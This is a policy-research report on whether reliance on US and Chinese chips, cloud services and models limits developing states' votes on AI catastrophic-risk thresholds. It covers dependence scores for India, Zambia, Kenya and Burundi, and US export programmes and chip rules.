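# Do US and Chinese AI Suppliers Constrain Developing States' Positions on AI Risk Limits?

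## What exactly is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Most developing states get their artificial intelligence from abroad. They buy or borrow the chips, the cloud services, the models and often the money to pay for them from the United States or China, the two countries that are home to nearly all of the leading AI firms. Meanwhile diplomats, many of them at the United Nations, have started to argue over whether the world needs common limits on the most dangerous AI systems, and over which countries should help to write them. Developing states have the numbers there. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, has more than 130 members, and the UN has 193. (China works alongside the group, and "developing state" here leaves China out. The term does take in a few rich members, such as Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.)

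One view is that a dependent state will vote on AI limits much as its supplier country does. A state is dependent if it could not replace its American cloud contracts or Chinese loans quickly or affordably. If this view is right, adding another hundred governments to the talks would leave the limits roughly where Washington and Beijing would have put them anyway.

### Thresholds and the AI stack

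The limits at issue are catastrophic thresholds, meaning levels of AI capability or risk beyond which development or release must stop or meet strict conditions. OpenAI included one in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to assess its own models. Under that policy, a model is "critical" in cyber security if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, not only before it sells access.

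Developers set most thresholds of this kind themselves, though a few laws add to them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and it puts extra duties on the model's maker. California's 2025 law on frontier AI lets large developers choose their own thresholds but requires them to publish their choices. We have so far found no worldwide vote of states that set a catastrophic threshold, so all the evidence on how developing states would vote on one is indirect.

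In June 2026 the US showed what a supplier state can do on its own. Its Commerce Department told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, stress that the department published no criteria and at first made no exceptions for allies. Foreign users regained access to the more widely available model on 1 July, with tighter guardrails. The French president complained in public, but neither he nor anyone else outside Washington had a vote in the decision.

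A government can do this because AI runs on a stack of layers that depend on one another: chips, data centres and cloud services, data, models, security, and applications. A hospital's diagnostic tool, for example, is an application that calls on a model. The model runs on chips in a data centre, which a cloud company operates under the laws of its home country. Whoever controls one layer can stop everything above it, and only a few firms control some of the layers. *The Compute Hierarchy*, from the Abu Dhabi think tank TRENDS, puts Nvidia's share of the world market for AI graphics chips at an estimated 88 per cent, and the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google in large-scale cloud services at well over 60 per cent. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's continuing permission, free a country only at the model layer, because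 it still needs chips and data centres to run them.

### The five premises

For the claim to hold, five things have to be true together:

1. Developing states depend on American or Chinese suppliers.
2. The suppliers' terms, or simply their power, give them a hold over those states' policy.
3. That hold changes votes on AI limits.
4. Without it, these states would vote differently.
5. Their votes affect where thresholds fall.

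Premise 1 looks the safest. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and that all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models come from those two countries. But a state that buys from a supplier may still be able to leave it, and this can vary by layer of the technology within one country. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) reviews 775 data centres and finds large investments in India and South Africa, both G77 members, that appear to lie outside the reach of American and Chinese operators. Even so, a state that owns a data centre can still need an export licence for the chips inside it.

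Premise 2 has the most published support. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* puts it most bluntly: "The mere fact of dependence creates leverage." Woodward and Rogoyski call access to models "an instrument of alignment diplomacy", since a government that can cut off access can also restore it selectively. They cite the limits on cooperation with China that the UAE accepted in its AI partnership with the United States. People who would like Washington to have this leverage agree that it exists. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expects the country that leads in deploying computing power worldwide to gain critical leverage over the rules for its use. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists political leverage among the benefits of winning the race to embed AI abroad. *The Differentiated Global South*, by Cai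 and Guan (2026) of Fudan University in Shanghai, describes how the concentration of capital and models deepens dependence on a handful of countries and large firms.

Agreement among people with such different aims is some evidence for the claim, but they mostly agree about what a supplier could do, and the best-documented case is mixed. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, regards the UAE as dependent on American technology and yet "a valued partner, not a vassal state", because Abu Dhabi used its capital, energy and location to win large concessions. Few members of the G77 have as much to trade. The conditions that the UAE accepted also concern technology and partners, and a promise about Chinese technology is different from a promise about how to vote at the UN.

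That gap is premise 3, which has little published support. The closest thing to a direct argument is in chapter 6 of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), *AI's Political Impact*. The chapter argues that when one country depends on another for trade, security and finance, the stronger country's power can shape the weaker one's technology choices without being used or even mentioned. Its precedent is the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on genetically modified organisms. States with closer ties to the European Union were more likely to ratify it early, while states closer to the United States were slower to support it or never did. The chapter describes a similar pattern in Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains, whose signatories tend to rely on the United States for defence and trade.

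This evidence is suggestive but does not establish premise 3. Joining a treaty or coalition is different from voting on a limit. Countries with close ties to Europe may also have shared European attitudes to genetically modified crops, so the ties and the ratification could have a common cause. The World Bank acknowledges that some governments may have joined Pax Silica for the investment.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) discusses a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, telling governments that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter would link a supplier's technology coalition to a state's choice of international bodies, which is closer to a condition on how the state votes than any condition on chips. But the draft is undated, and Reuters could not establish whether the department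 would send it.

On the other side, Surasky (2025), in *Politics, Technology, and Trade*, scored all 193 UN members on whether they had presented, co-sponsored or late-sponsored two General Assembly resolutions on AI, then trained simple classifiers to predict which states had been active. A decision tree with the full set of variables classified 77.6 per cent of states correctly and relied mostly on digitalisation, democracy, the rule of law and readiness for AI. A tree trained only on trade dependence on the United States, China and the EU classified 62 per cent correctly. Surasky concludes that trade ties have limited influence. But the analysis is a blog post, it measures sponsorship rather than votes, and trade is a rough proxy for dependence on AI suppliers. He also does not report how accurate it would be to always guess the more common answer, so even the 62 per cent is hard to interpret.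 The results are still a reason not to take premise 3 for granted.

Suppose two states vote with the United States, their supplier, against a proposed ceiling on model training. One thinks the ceiling would lock latecomers out of the industry. The other wanted the ceiling but fears for its chip licences. Both show alignment with a supplier, which means voting as the supplier votes, whatever the reason. Only the second shows supplier influence, the part of that alignment that dependence causes. If a state sides with its supplier in 80 per cent of votes and would have done so in 70 per cent had it not depended on any supplier, the influence is ten percentage points. The 80 per cent comes from public voting records, but the 70 per cent is a guess, because nobody can observe how the state would have voted without that dependence.

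States rarely explain their votes. When the General Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI in early 2026, Tunisia abstained, as did Ukraine, which is not a G77 member. Ukraine's delegate objected to an expert whom Russia had nominated. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* contains no explanation from Tunisia, and a table of votes would show both simply as abstentions.

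Premise 4 is about that missing 70. It follows from premise 3, since a hold can only change a vote if the government would otherwise have voted differently, but researchers can test it separately by asking what a government wants before anyone pressures it. The early evidence does not fit the claim well. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines 35 speeches and statements from ten African governments and the African Union, along with thirteen national AI strategies and the Union's own. AI was presented throughout as a route to development. Where governments did discuss risk, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias and lost jobs, and they paid little attention to the dangers of increasingly capable frontier systems. A government with no settled view on catastrophic risk might not vote for a strict threshold even without pressure from any supplier.

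Iluobe and Selvan, however, attribute part of this neglect to outside influence and to incentives that favour adoption. If suppliers help to form a government's preferences, it is hard to define what that government would want without them, and a researcher who takes stated preferences at face value will understate the influence. The direction of change also matters, because if half of the states freed from supplier constraints moved towards stricter limits and half towards looser ones, premise 4 would be true of every one of them but the overall balance might hardly shift.

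Premise 5 can fail even if the other four hold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction with no frontier developer, which therefore cannot regulate at the point where developers create models. It can influence only how firms deploy those models and what they must demonstrate. Some proposals for limits would build this inequality in. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence and would be the first members of its Executive Council. The treaty is meant to have few parties so that it stays responsive. This is a researchers' proposal, and no government has adopted it. But under such a scheme, Ghana's preference would not change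 the threshold, even if Ghana could express it freely.

So if premise 5 is false, wider participation still changes little, but because the votes do not decide anything rather than because suppliers have leverage over them. A second source of chips or a good open-weight model might help if dependence on suppliers changes how states vote. But if the votes don't affect the outcome, a developing state could end its dependence and still face the same thresholds, and reformers would have to work on the decision rules instead.

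### Who has argued it, and who disagrees

No published work found so far combines all five premises in one argument. The World Bank chapter comes closest, arguing for the first two and giving a precedent relevant to the third. *The Politics of Inevitability* (Schoemaker 2026) argues that states unlikely ever to host a frontier laboratory now face a narrow choice of blocs, with access to computing power conditional on political alignment, and that having so few options is itself a form of pressure. It applies this argument to the choice of a governance model, but not to votes or thresholds. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji 2026) describes a cycle in which technological dependence and exclusion from rule-making reinforce each other. It recommends meaningful participation, which would change little if the full claim is true.

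Aspen Digital's *AI Geopolitics Beyond the US-China Rivalry* credits Global South countries with considerable influence in multilateral institutions, where they represent most of the world's people. In the General Assembly debate on the scientific panel, Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the G77 and China, asked for frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. The Assembly later appointed the panel over American objections. But General Assembly resolutions are generally not binding, so a majority there can create a panel but cannot make a company in California stop a training run. Washington, which rejects global AI governance according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, would rather set standards in practice by spreading American technology.

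A better case for participation rests on states' influence as intermediaries rather than on their number of votes. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) compares South Korea (outside the G77), Singapore and India, and finds that such states can use their position between the United States and China to influence governance by delaying, hedging, aligning selectively and mediating between rival sets of norms. They can do this because neither power can credibly verify the other's AI capabilities or commitments, which gives a trusted third party something useful to offer. All three states are technologically capable, which limits how well the finding generalizes to states that are not.

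At the UN dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, Costa Rica suggested a less demanding route, in which coalitions of states would aim for a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, with shared terminology, comparable risk classifications and compatible incident reports. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) presents these as technical measures that states could build even while tensions rise. They may matter more to thresholds than they seem to, because a small state that helps design the scale on which thresholds are set has some say over where anyone can set them.

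## How dependent are developing states, and on which supplier?

Premise 1, that developing states depend on American or Chinese suppliers, is broadly true. Almost every developing state that runs AI on its own soil appears to use American-designed chips, and American firms sell most of the cloud services it can rent. Chinese firms run data centres in parts of Africa and South Asia, and their open-weight models are spreading. But a country can replace some layers of the AI stack in weeks and others hardly at all. Many countries also use so little AI that being cut off by a supplier would do them little harm today.

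### Where the 90 per cent figure comes from

Woodward and Rogoyski's August 2026 figure of about 90 per cent for the American and Chinese share of frontier computing power rests on an estimate that was already more than a year old. They took the figure from CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), a catalogue of government-backed AI projects outside those two countries. A footnote on the index's web page, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, leads back to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. Epoch estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance (GPU clusters are linked groups of the chips that do most AI work) and China had 15 per cent.

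The sample was also small, covering by Epoch AI's estimate 10 to 20 per cent of global cluster performance. Epoch thought the country shares were broadly right anyway, but it has since retired the database. In October 2026 it published a different estimate, based on customs records and domestic chip production and summarised in *Geopolitics of AI*. By this count, 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 per cent for everyone else, compared with 10 per cent in the earlier estimate. The two estimates measure different things, so the difference is not evidence that the combined US and Chinese share has fallen. Customs records are also unreliable for China, because Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips amounted to roughly a third of the country's computing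 power through 2025.

Neither estimate measures control. CNAS wrote that the computing power "is in" the two countries, and Woodward and Rogoyski changed this to "control". Location and control differ because an American company that runs a data centre in Jakarta answers to American law as well as Indonesian law. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, by Richardson and colleagues, estimates how far this extends the US government's legal reach. It starts from an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States. Weighted by investment, American firms operate 48 per cent of the projects elsewhere, so the US government has a possible legal hold over 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48), or about 76 per cent of the total. This figure is rough because it uses investment as a proxy for capacity, and it will be too high if Chinese data centres are missing from the public record.

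### Chips

Chips are the hardest layer to replace. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed GPUs in every AI project outside the United States for which they had GPU information. In CNAS's index, Nvidia alone supplies the GPUs for 45 per cent of infrastructure projects. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any government-backed computing project outside China doing entirely without American technology in the near term.

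Huawei is the obvious alternative to Nvidia, but Epoch AI estimates that it will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Chinese firms also want Huawei's AI chips, so a developing state that placed a large order would be competing with them. Engineers would also have to rework programs written for Nvidia's chips before they ran well on Huawei's.

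Some buyers get around export controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, which Epoch AI interprets as a sign of chip smuggling. But most G77 members lack the money and trading networks that allow China to do this at scale.

However, a chip ban takes time to hurt a country, because installed chips keep working after the supplier stops selling. The country feels the ban when it wants to expand or when its machines wear out. A supplier that controls chips therefore has strong influence over a state's plans but much less over the services the state already runs.

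### Data centres and cloud

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study, examines how much AI computing power is located in a country, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies sell the chips inside. A data centre in one country can belong to a company from a second and run on chips from a third. The study counts the cloud regions (clusters of large, linked data centres) of nine American, Chinese and European providers that make up about 70 per cent of the world market.

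ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports 225 cloud regions, of which 132, spread across 33 countries, had AI chips. In 24 of those countries the chips were good enough to train models, while the other nine had only chips suited to inference (running finished models). Brazil was the only country in South America with any AI chips, and South Africa the only one in Africa. The Decoder reports that American firms ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese firms 39 and European firms six. Since only 22 of the 132 were in China, Chinese firms must have run at least 17 elsewhere.

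According to the OECD's account of the method, the census records which chips a provider offers in each region but not how many, so a region with a few dozen GPUs counts the same as one with tens of thousands. It also leaves out smaller local providers, but it is still the best available for comparing countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) repeats the labels that the Oxford team gave the groups in an earlier version: "Compute North" for countries with training chips, "Compute South" for those with inference chips only, and "Compute Desert" for those with none. On the 2025 numbers, about 160 countries would be in the last group. Companies in those countries can still use AI. A firm in Lima, for example, can rent chips in São Paulo over the internet, but it then depends on the provider, the provider's home government and Brazil.

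Richardson and colleagues studied data centres of all kinds, using data up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18 per cent of the 775 projects but accounted for 48 per cent of the investment. Chinese companies operated 8 per cent of the projects and accounted for 5 per cent of the investment, and their share of the AI investment rounds to zero. In 26 countries the only operators with recorded investment were American, and in eight they were Chinese. These figures are quite uncertain because 36 per cent of the investment had no identified operator. The shares may also have changed since 2024, as CNAS counts more new government-backed infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

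Dependence on a cloud provider is much more immediate than dependence on chips, because service stops the same day the provider closes an account. A customer can move an ordinary database or website to another provider in weeks or months, but software that relies on one provider's special tools may need rewriting. For this reason, a February 2026 Brookings paper recommends that governments require portability in their procurement rules. Moving from Amazon to Microsoft does not help a government that is worried about US pressure, since both companies are subject to US law. To avoid that, it has to find a Chinese, European or local operator.

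Building at home takes longer and can go wrong. About 12 per cent of the projects that Richardson and colleagues tracked reported delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers, and the rate was above average in Malaysia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Kenya. The typical causes were politics and regulation, or shortages of money, energy, talent and chips. Budgets also vary enormously. The Abu Dhabi government's "sovereign" AI cloud, run by the American company Oracle, has a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs. The University of Cape Town's shared computing project for African researchers has a grant of about $4.2 million and aims for 100 users in its first year.

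A national data centre is expensive, and according to CNAS it shifts a country's exposure from one layer of the American technology stack to another rather than removing it. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI takes a similar view of the sovereignty packages that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell. These packages give buyers more control over where their data and models are kept, but often only change the form of their dependence.

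### Models, and what open weights change

There are two ways to use someone else's model. The first is through an interface, usually called an API. A hospital's software sends a question over the internet to the developer's servers, which run the model and send back an answer. The hospital never has a copy of the model. The developer can change it, raise the price or refuse the request, and its government can order it to, as the US export directive of June 2026 showed. Switching to a different developer is fairly easy and may take a few weeks of changes and testing. But if the US government caused the problem, switching to another leading American model won't solve it, and the hospital has to accept a Chinese model or a weaker one.

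The second way is to download an open-weight model. Once a state has a copy on its own machines, nobody abroad can switch it off. This removes a supplier's quickest and most frightening power, but the state still depends on suppliers in four other ways.

The first dependence is on chips. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it takes up about 2,800 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has about 140 gigabytes of memory, so it takes about 20 of these chips just to load the model. Smaller models need far fewer.

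A ministry without suitable machines will run its open model on a rented foreign cloud, so the cloud provider, rather than the model's developer, can cut off its access. The ministry can then move the model to another host, which it couldn't do with a closed model.

A state that has downloaded a model can keep that version, but it depends on the developer to build and release the next one. The downloaded model does not include information about new events, software or security flaws unless somebody retrains it.

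The last source of dependence is a shortage of the skills needed to retrain models. Singh and Sengupta, two researchers at the consultancy Accenture, point out in *Sovereign AI* (2025) that a model can start out under national control and drift back into foreign dependence through updates, user feedback and links to outside services. They think India lacks a coordinated approach to retraining, even though it has far more AI engineers than most developing states.

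How much a state gives up by falling back on open weights depends on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a test that the British and American governments' AI evaluators ran on Kimi K3 in July 2026. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. (The evaluators had turned off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get that performance.) That gap would matter to a state that wants AI to defend its power grid, but it may hardly matter for other work. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted a national model well below the frontier and found that it translated confidential documents better than one of Meta's models.

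Governments already rely on open-weight models. CNAS found that 14 of the 25 national model projects that disclose their foundation use Llama, from the American company Meta. Chinese models were largely absent before 2025, but CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) finds them in six countries. Alibaba's Qwen appears in projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates. The sixth country is Kazakhstan, which is not in the G77 and had direct help from a Chinese lab with its model. Uganda's use of Qwen probably gives Beijing less leverage than a Chinese-run data centre would, because Alibaba cannot take back the downloaded weights.

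About 40 per cent of the model projects that CNAS tracks now train models from scratch, but two-thirds of those models have fewer than 70 billion parameters. Larger models are expensive even for rich countries. A South Korean consortium trained its own 519-billion-parameter model in about 73 days, using 1,024 to 1,536 H200 chips from the American company Nvidia.

### Data, security and applications

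Data is the layer that developing states are most likely to own already, but a foreign company may store it. The United States and China both have laws that require their companies to hand over data on request, wherever it is stored. Requiring citizens' records to stay in the country doesn't prevent this if a foreign company runs the servers. A state can usually copy its data to another host without much delay, unless its only usable copy is in one provider's format.

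Evidence on security is limited. Cloud operators handle much of the routine security work, such as patches and access controls, so a state that switches cloud operators also changes much of its security. Tools that find software flaws depend more on the AI model.

Developing states are often small customers for AI applications. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes consumer AI systems in Latin America and the Caribbean as overwhelmingly built, hosted and updated abroad. A government that accounts for a tiny share of a provider's sales may find that the provider does not have to answer its complaints. Replacing an application requires new contracts, staff training and often new links to old records, so replacing a hospital system, for example, could plausibly take a year. Donated access can create the same dependence. The $200 million partnership that Anthropic and the Gates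 Foundation announced in May 2026 includes usage credits for health and education programmes in poorer countries. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* suggests that partners should also pay for evaluation tools that work with any model and would outlast a single provider.

### Four states compared

The scores below are rough judgements, because published measurements of switching time are scarce. They run from 0 to 3:

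- 0 means that the state would barely notice a cut-off.
- 1 means that it could replace the supplier within about a year at a bearable cost.
- 2 means that a replacement would take longer or hurt a lot.
- 3 means that there is no adequate replacement in sight.

A score of 2 or 3 meets the definition of a dependent state. Security gets the same score as cloud, and applications get the same score as models, because they mostly depend on those layers.

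| State | Chips | Data centres and cloud | Data | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3 (US) | 2 (mostly US, some domestic) | 1 (mostly domestic) | 2 (US, some domestic) |
| Zambia | 0 now, 3 if it builds (probably US) | 2 (China) | 1 (China hosts) | 1 (unclear) |
| Kenya | 2 (US, mostly rented) | 1 (US and China) | 1 (mixed hosts) | 2 (probably US) |
| Burundi | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

**India** relies mostly on American suppliers. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle as operators of cloud regions there. India also has 11 government-backed AI projects, the most of any country in the CNAS index, and large data centres with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. These give it alternatives, but moving the country's work to them would be slow, and the lack of an identifiable American or Chinese operator doesn't prove that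 an Indian firm is in charge. Singh and Sengupta rate India as fairly strong on data and computing infrastructure and weaker on models, though it has home-grown ones such as Sarvam's. Chips score a 3 because India doesn't design or make substitutes at scale.

**Zambia** is the example of dependence on Chinese suppliers. Richardson and colleagues list it among the African countries where Chinese operators are concentrated, and not among the five where they found a mix of American and Chinese operators. Rebuilding elsewhere would take time and money that Zambia is short of, so the cloud scores 2. However, the Chinese-run sites are mostly ordinary data centres. Chinese companies had a role in only 0.3 per cent of AI project investment in the dataset, and the GPUs in AI projects were American wherever the researchers could check. If Zambia builds serious AI capacity, it could depend on both countries,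 since it may well need US permission for the chips and a Chinese firm to run the building.

Kenya already has both American and Chinese suppliers. American firms account for the larger share of the investment there, and the dataset also lists a Kenyan operator, Africa Data Centres. More suppliers are arriving on the continent. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) mentions Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centres and Microsoft's partnership with G42, an Emirati company. If one supplier withdrew, Kenya could move ordinary work to another, so cloud scores 1. AI work is harder to move. The Oxford census found no AI cloud region in Kenya, which suggests that Kenyan firms rent most of their AI computing from abroad. New limits on chip exports to Kenya would therefore slow future building more than current use, so chips score 2. Models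 score 2 on the assumption that most users reach American models through an interface and lack the machines to host a good open one, though there is little hard data on this.

**Burundi** scores 0 throughout, inferred from the groups it belongs to. It is a low-income country, and in Africa the census found AI cloud regions only in South Africa. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87 per cent of the world's cloud exports, and that low-income countries bought close to none of them in 2023. Lower-middle-income countries, which include India and Kenya, bought 2 per cent.

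India gets the highest scores, even though it has the strongest AI sector of the four states, because it has the most to lose from a cut-off. The table leaves out its huge market and its own engineers, which should help it bargain. The scores measure how much damage a supplier could do. They don't measure whether a supplier would link that damage to a vote on catastrophic thresholds, or whether the state would give in.

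States like Burundi may not stay at zero for long. CNAS records ten countries that started their first government-backed AI project in the first half of 2026, including Ghana, Nepal, Pakistan, Papua New Guinea and Paraguay. Nearly all ten are lower- or middle-income economies, and most such projects rely on foreign technology. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, argues that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than controlling it. A finance minister who agrees will accept a good deal of dependence, and may want to stay on good terms with a supplier even before the country buys its chips.

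## What do American and Chinese AI offers ask of the buyer?

No published American or Chinese terms found so far mention a buyer's votes on AI limits. The American terms are mostly meant to keep China out, by restricting who can take part in a sale and who can use the chips afterwards. The Chinese terms are harder to judge, because Chinese lenders and companies publish few of their contracts. But both governments have put diplomatic commitments into other deals with developing states, so a clause about AI votes would not be a big change for either.

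### The American export programme

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a programme for exporting the whole American AI stack. One aim, quoted by the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, was to ensure that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". A governance model could include rules on dangerous AI, so the White House hoped to influence how other countries regulate. However, the programme's published terms don't make adopting American governance models a condition of sale.

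The US Department of Commerce launched the American AI Exports Program on 21 October 2025, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. In March 2026 it announced two kinds of seller, described in its *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026). A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team of companies that can supply every layer of the AI stack. An "on-demand" consortium forms for one foreign deal and supplies only the layers that deal needs.

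Companies submitted 78 applications to form pre-set consortia during the window from 1 April to 30 June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November, Commerce named the first 33 consortia. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* counts only 19 lead companies because several lead more than one consortium. Commerce has not necessarily rejected the other 45 applications. It opened the on-demand route on 30 November but does not appear to have announced any deals under it yet.

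By November Commerce had also renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, with SI standing for "Super Intelligence". Buyers can infer little from the new name. *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export 'Super Intelligence'* (Stan, 2026) describes one of the chosen packages as Salesforce's cloud platform, data-management tools and AI agents that run on Salesforce's and other firms' models.

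The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each consortium to offer five layers: hardware (which here includes cloud services), data pipelines, models, security and applications. Buyers don't have to take all five.

The Commerce Department presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51 per cent of the value of its hardware comes from manufacturing in the United States, counting American inputs, assembly and related services. A package that falls short can still qualify.

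For a model to qualify, Americans must own and control at least 51 per cent of the company that holds the rights to it. An open-weight model also qualifies if a company that meets the same ownership and control requirement deploys and supports it, as long as no Chinese-controlled company developed it. This excludes the Qwen models that Egypt and Uganda have used in national projects. In exceptional cases a foreign firm can supply the model or most of the hardware, but only for its home country. India's Sarvam, for example, could in principle provide the model in a package for India, but not in one for Kenya.

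The exclusion of Chinese companies goes further than the model test, since no Chinese-controlled company can be a consortium member, subcontractor or local partner. The call uses the term "country of concern", which currently means China, including Hong Kong and Macau, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*. Another law-firm analysis, Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026), calls the exclusion "near total". The remaining gap seems to be in hardware, where applicants must disclose Chinese products, which implies that Commerce might accept some.

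These rules restrict who can install and run a package. A Zambian ministry that bought one could not use a Chinese-owned contractor to set it up, even though Chinese operators have a strong position in Zambia's data centres. But no clause in the call would stop the ministry from renting a Huawei cloud service under a separate contract.

Commerce also favors proposals for markets where American officials could sway a buyer who is choosing between American and Chinese technology. A government already committed to American suppliers is a lower priority, which gives a developing state a reason to keep a Chinese bid open. Until it signs, a state with offers from both countries may have more bargaining power than its dependence would suggest.

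The US Commerce Department considers whether a proposed AI export package would produce results consistent with American cybersecurity standards, or with comparable frameworks that suit the target market. American standards could therefore spread without any government voting for them. But these standards are about protecting systems from attack, so a country could adopt all of them without taking a position on how capable a model should be allowed to become.

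Once a consortium is designated, American officials may introduce it to foreign governments, promote its package, prioritise its export-licence applications and refer it to federal lenders. Applicants can ask for loans, guarantees, equity investment or political-risk insurance. Commerce guarantees none of this, and each lender applies its own rules. Faster licensing may be the most valuable benefit, since the second Mondaq analysis cites reports of large licensing backlogs and an exodus of staff from Commerce.

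### Would the sales have happened anyway?

The obvious criticism of the programme is that it mostly supports deals that American firms would make without it. A lead company must already have experience selling abroad. It doesn't need a named buyer to apply, and Commerce does not award contracts to successful applicants. Salesforce told Stan's readers that its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. The financing benefit is a referral to existing lenders, so it adds money only if the lender would otherwise have missed the deal or turned it down.

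The criticism is less convincing where a licence delay or a cheaper Chinese bid could have stopped the sale. Commerce says it wants to favour these cases, but it is hard to know whether it does until companies report actual sales. A fair test would compare the designated firms' exports over a few years with those of rejected applicants, in markets where Chinese firms also compete.

If the programme adds few sales, it also adds little to Washington's leverage over buyers, which would then come mainly from export licences. The US government controlled those licences long before it had packages to promote.

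### Rules that stay with the chips

On the day it named the consortia, Commerce also released a new rule on exports of advanced chips. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It closes a gap that had let Chinese companies rent American chips in other countries after Washington stopped them from buying the chips.

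Part of the rule applies everywhere. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that will supply a lot of computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in Macau or in a group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China. The cut-off is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports TechCrunch's calculation that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

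The rule also covers later changes of use. Suppose a Kenyan data centre buys 2,000 H200 chips to serve local banks, and a year later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese video company. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the operator would need American authorisation for the change, even though the chips were already installed. The data centre also has to check who owns its customers. If the data centre will not share enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. Operators that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports.

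The rule gives the US government some influence over who can use installed chips for as long as the operator wants to buy more, but it doesn't let the government switch them off.

Another part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, all members of the G77. Commerce says there is a high risk that buyers in these countries will divert chips to China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only companies Washington has already approved. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary can add countries later.

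Sales to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement for those five countries, as long as the exporter reports them. An American cloud company can therefore get chips for its data centre in Jakarta without a licence, while an Indonesian company in the same city has to apply for one. This makes it easier for Indonesia to rent American computing power than to own chips, which pushes it towards cloud services, where a cut-off would hurt soonest. Designated consortia get faster licence reviews, so an Indonesian company that needs a licence has a reason to buy from them.

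For many other countries, the new rule is lighter than the Biden-era rule it rescinds. That rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, but the US government never enforced it.

The rule comes closest to making a demand on governments where it deals with evasion. According to The Vanguard USA, Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions or by adding companies to the Entity List, an American trade blacklist. A government could therefore suffer if its regulators fail to act on smuggling, but the rule does not threaten it over how its diplomats vote.

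### The UAE partnership and Pax Silica

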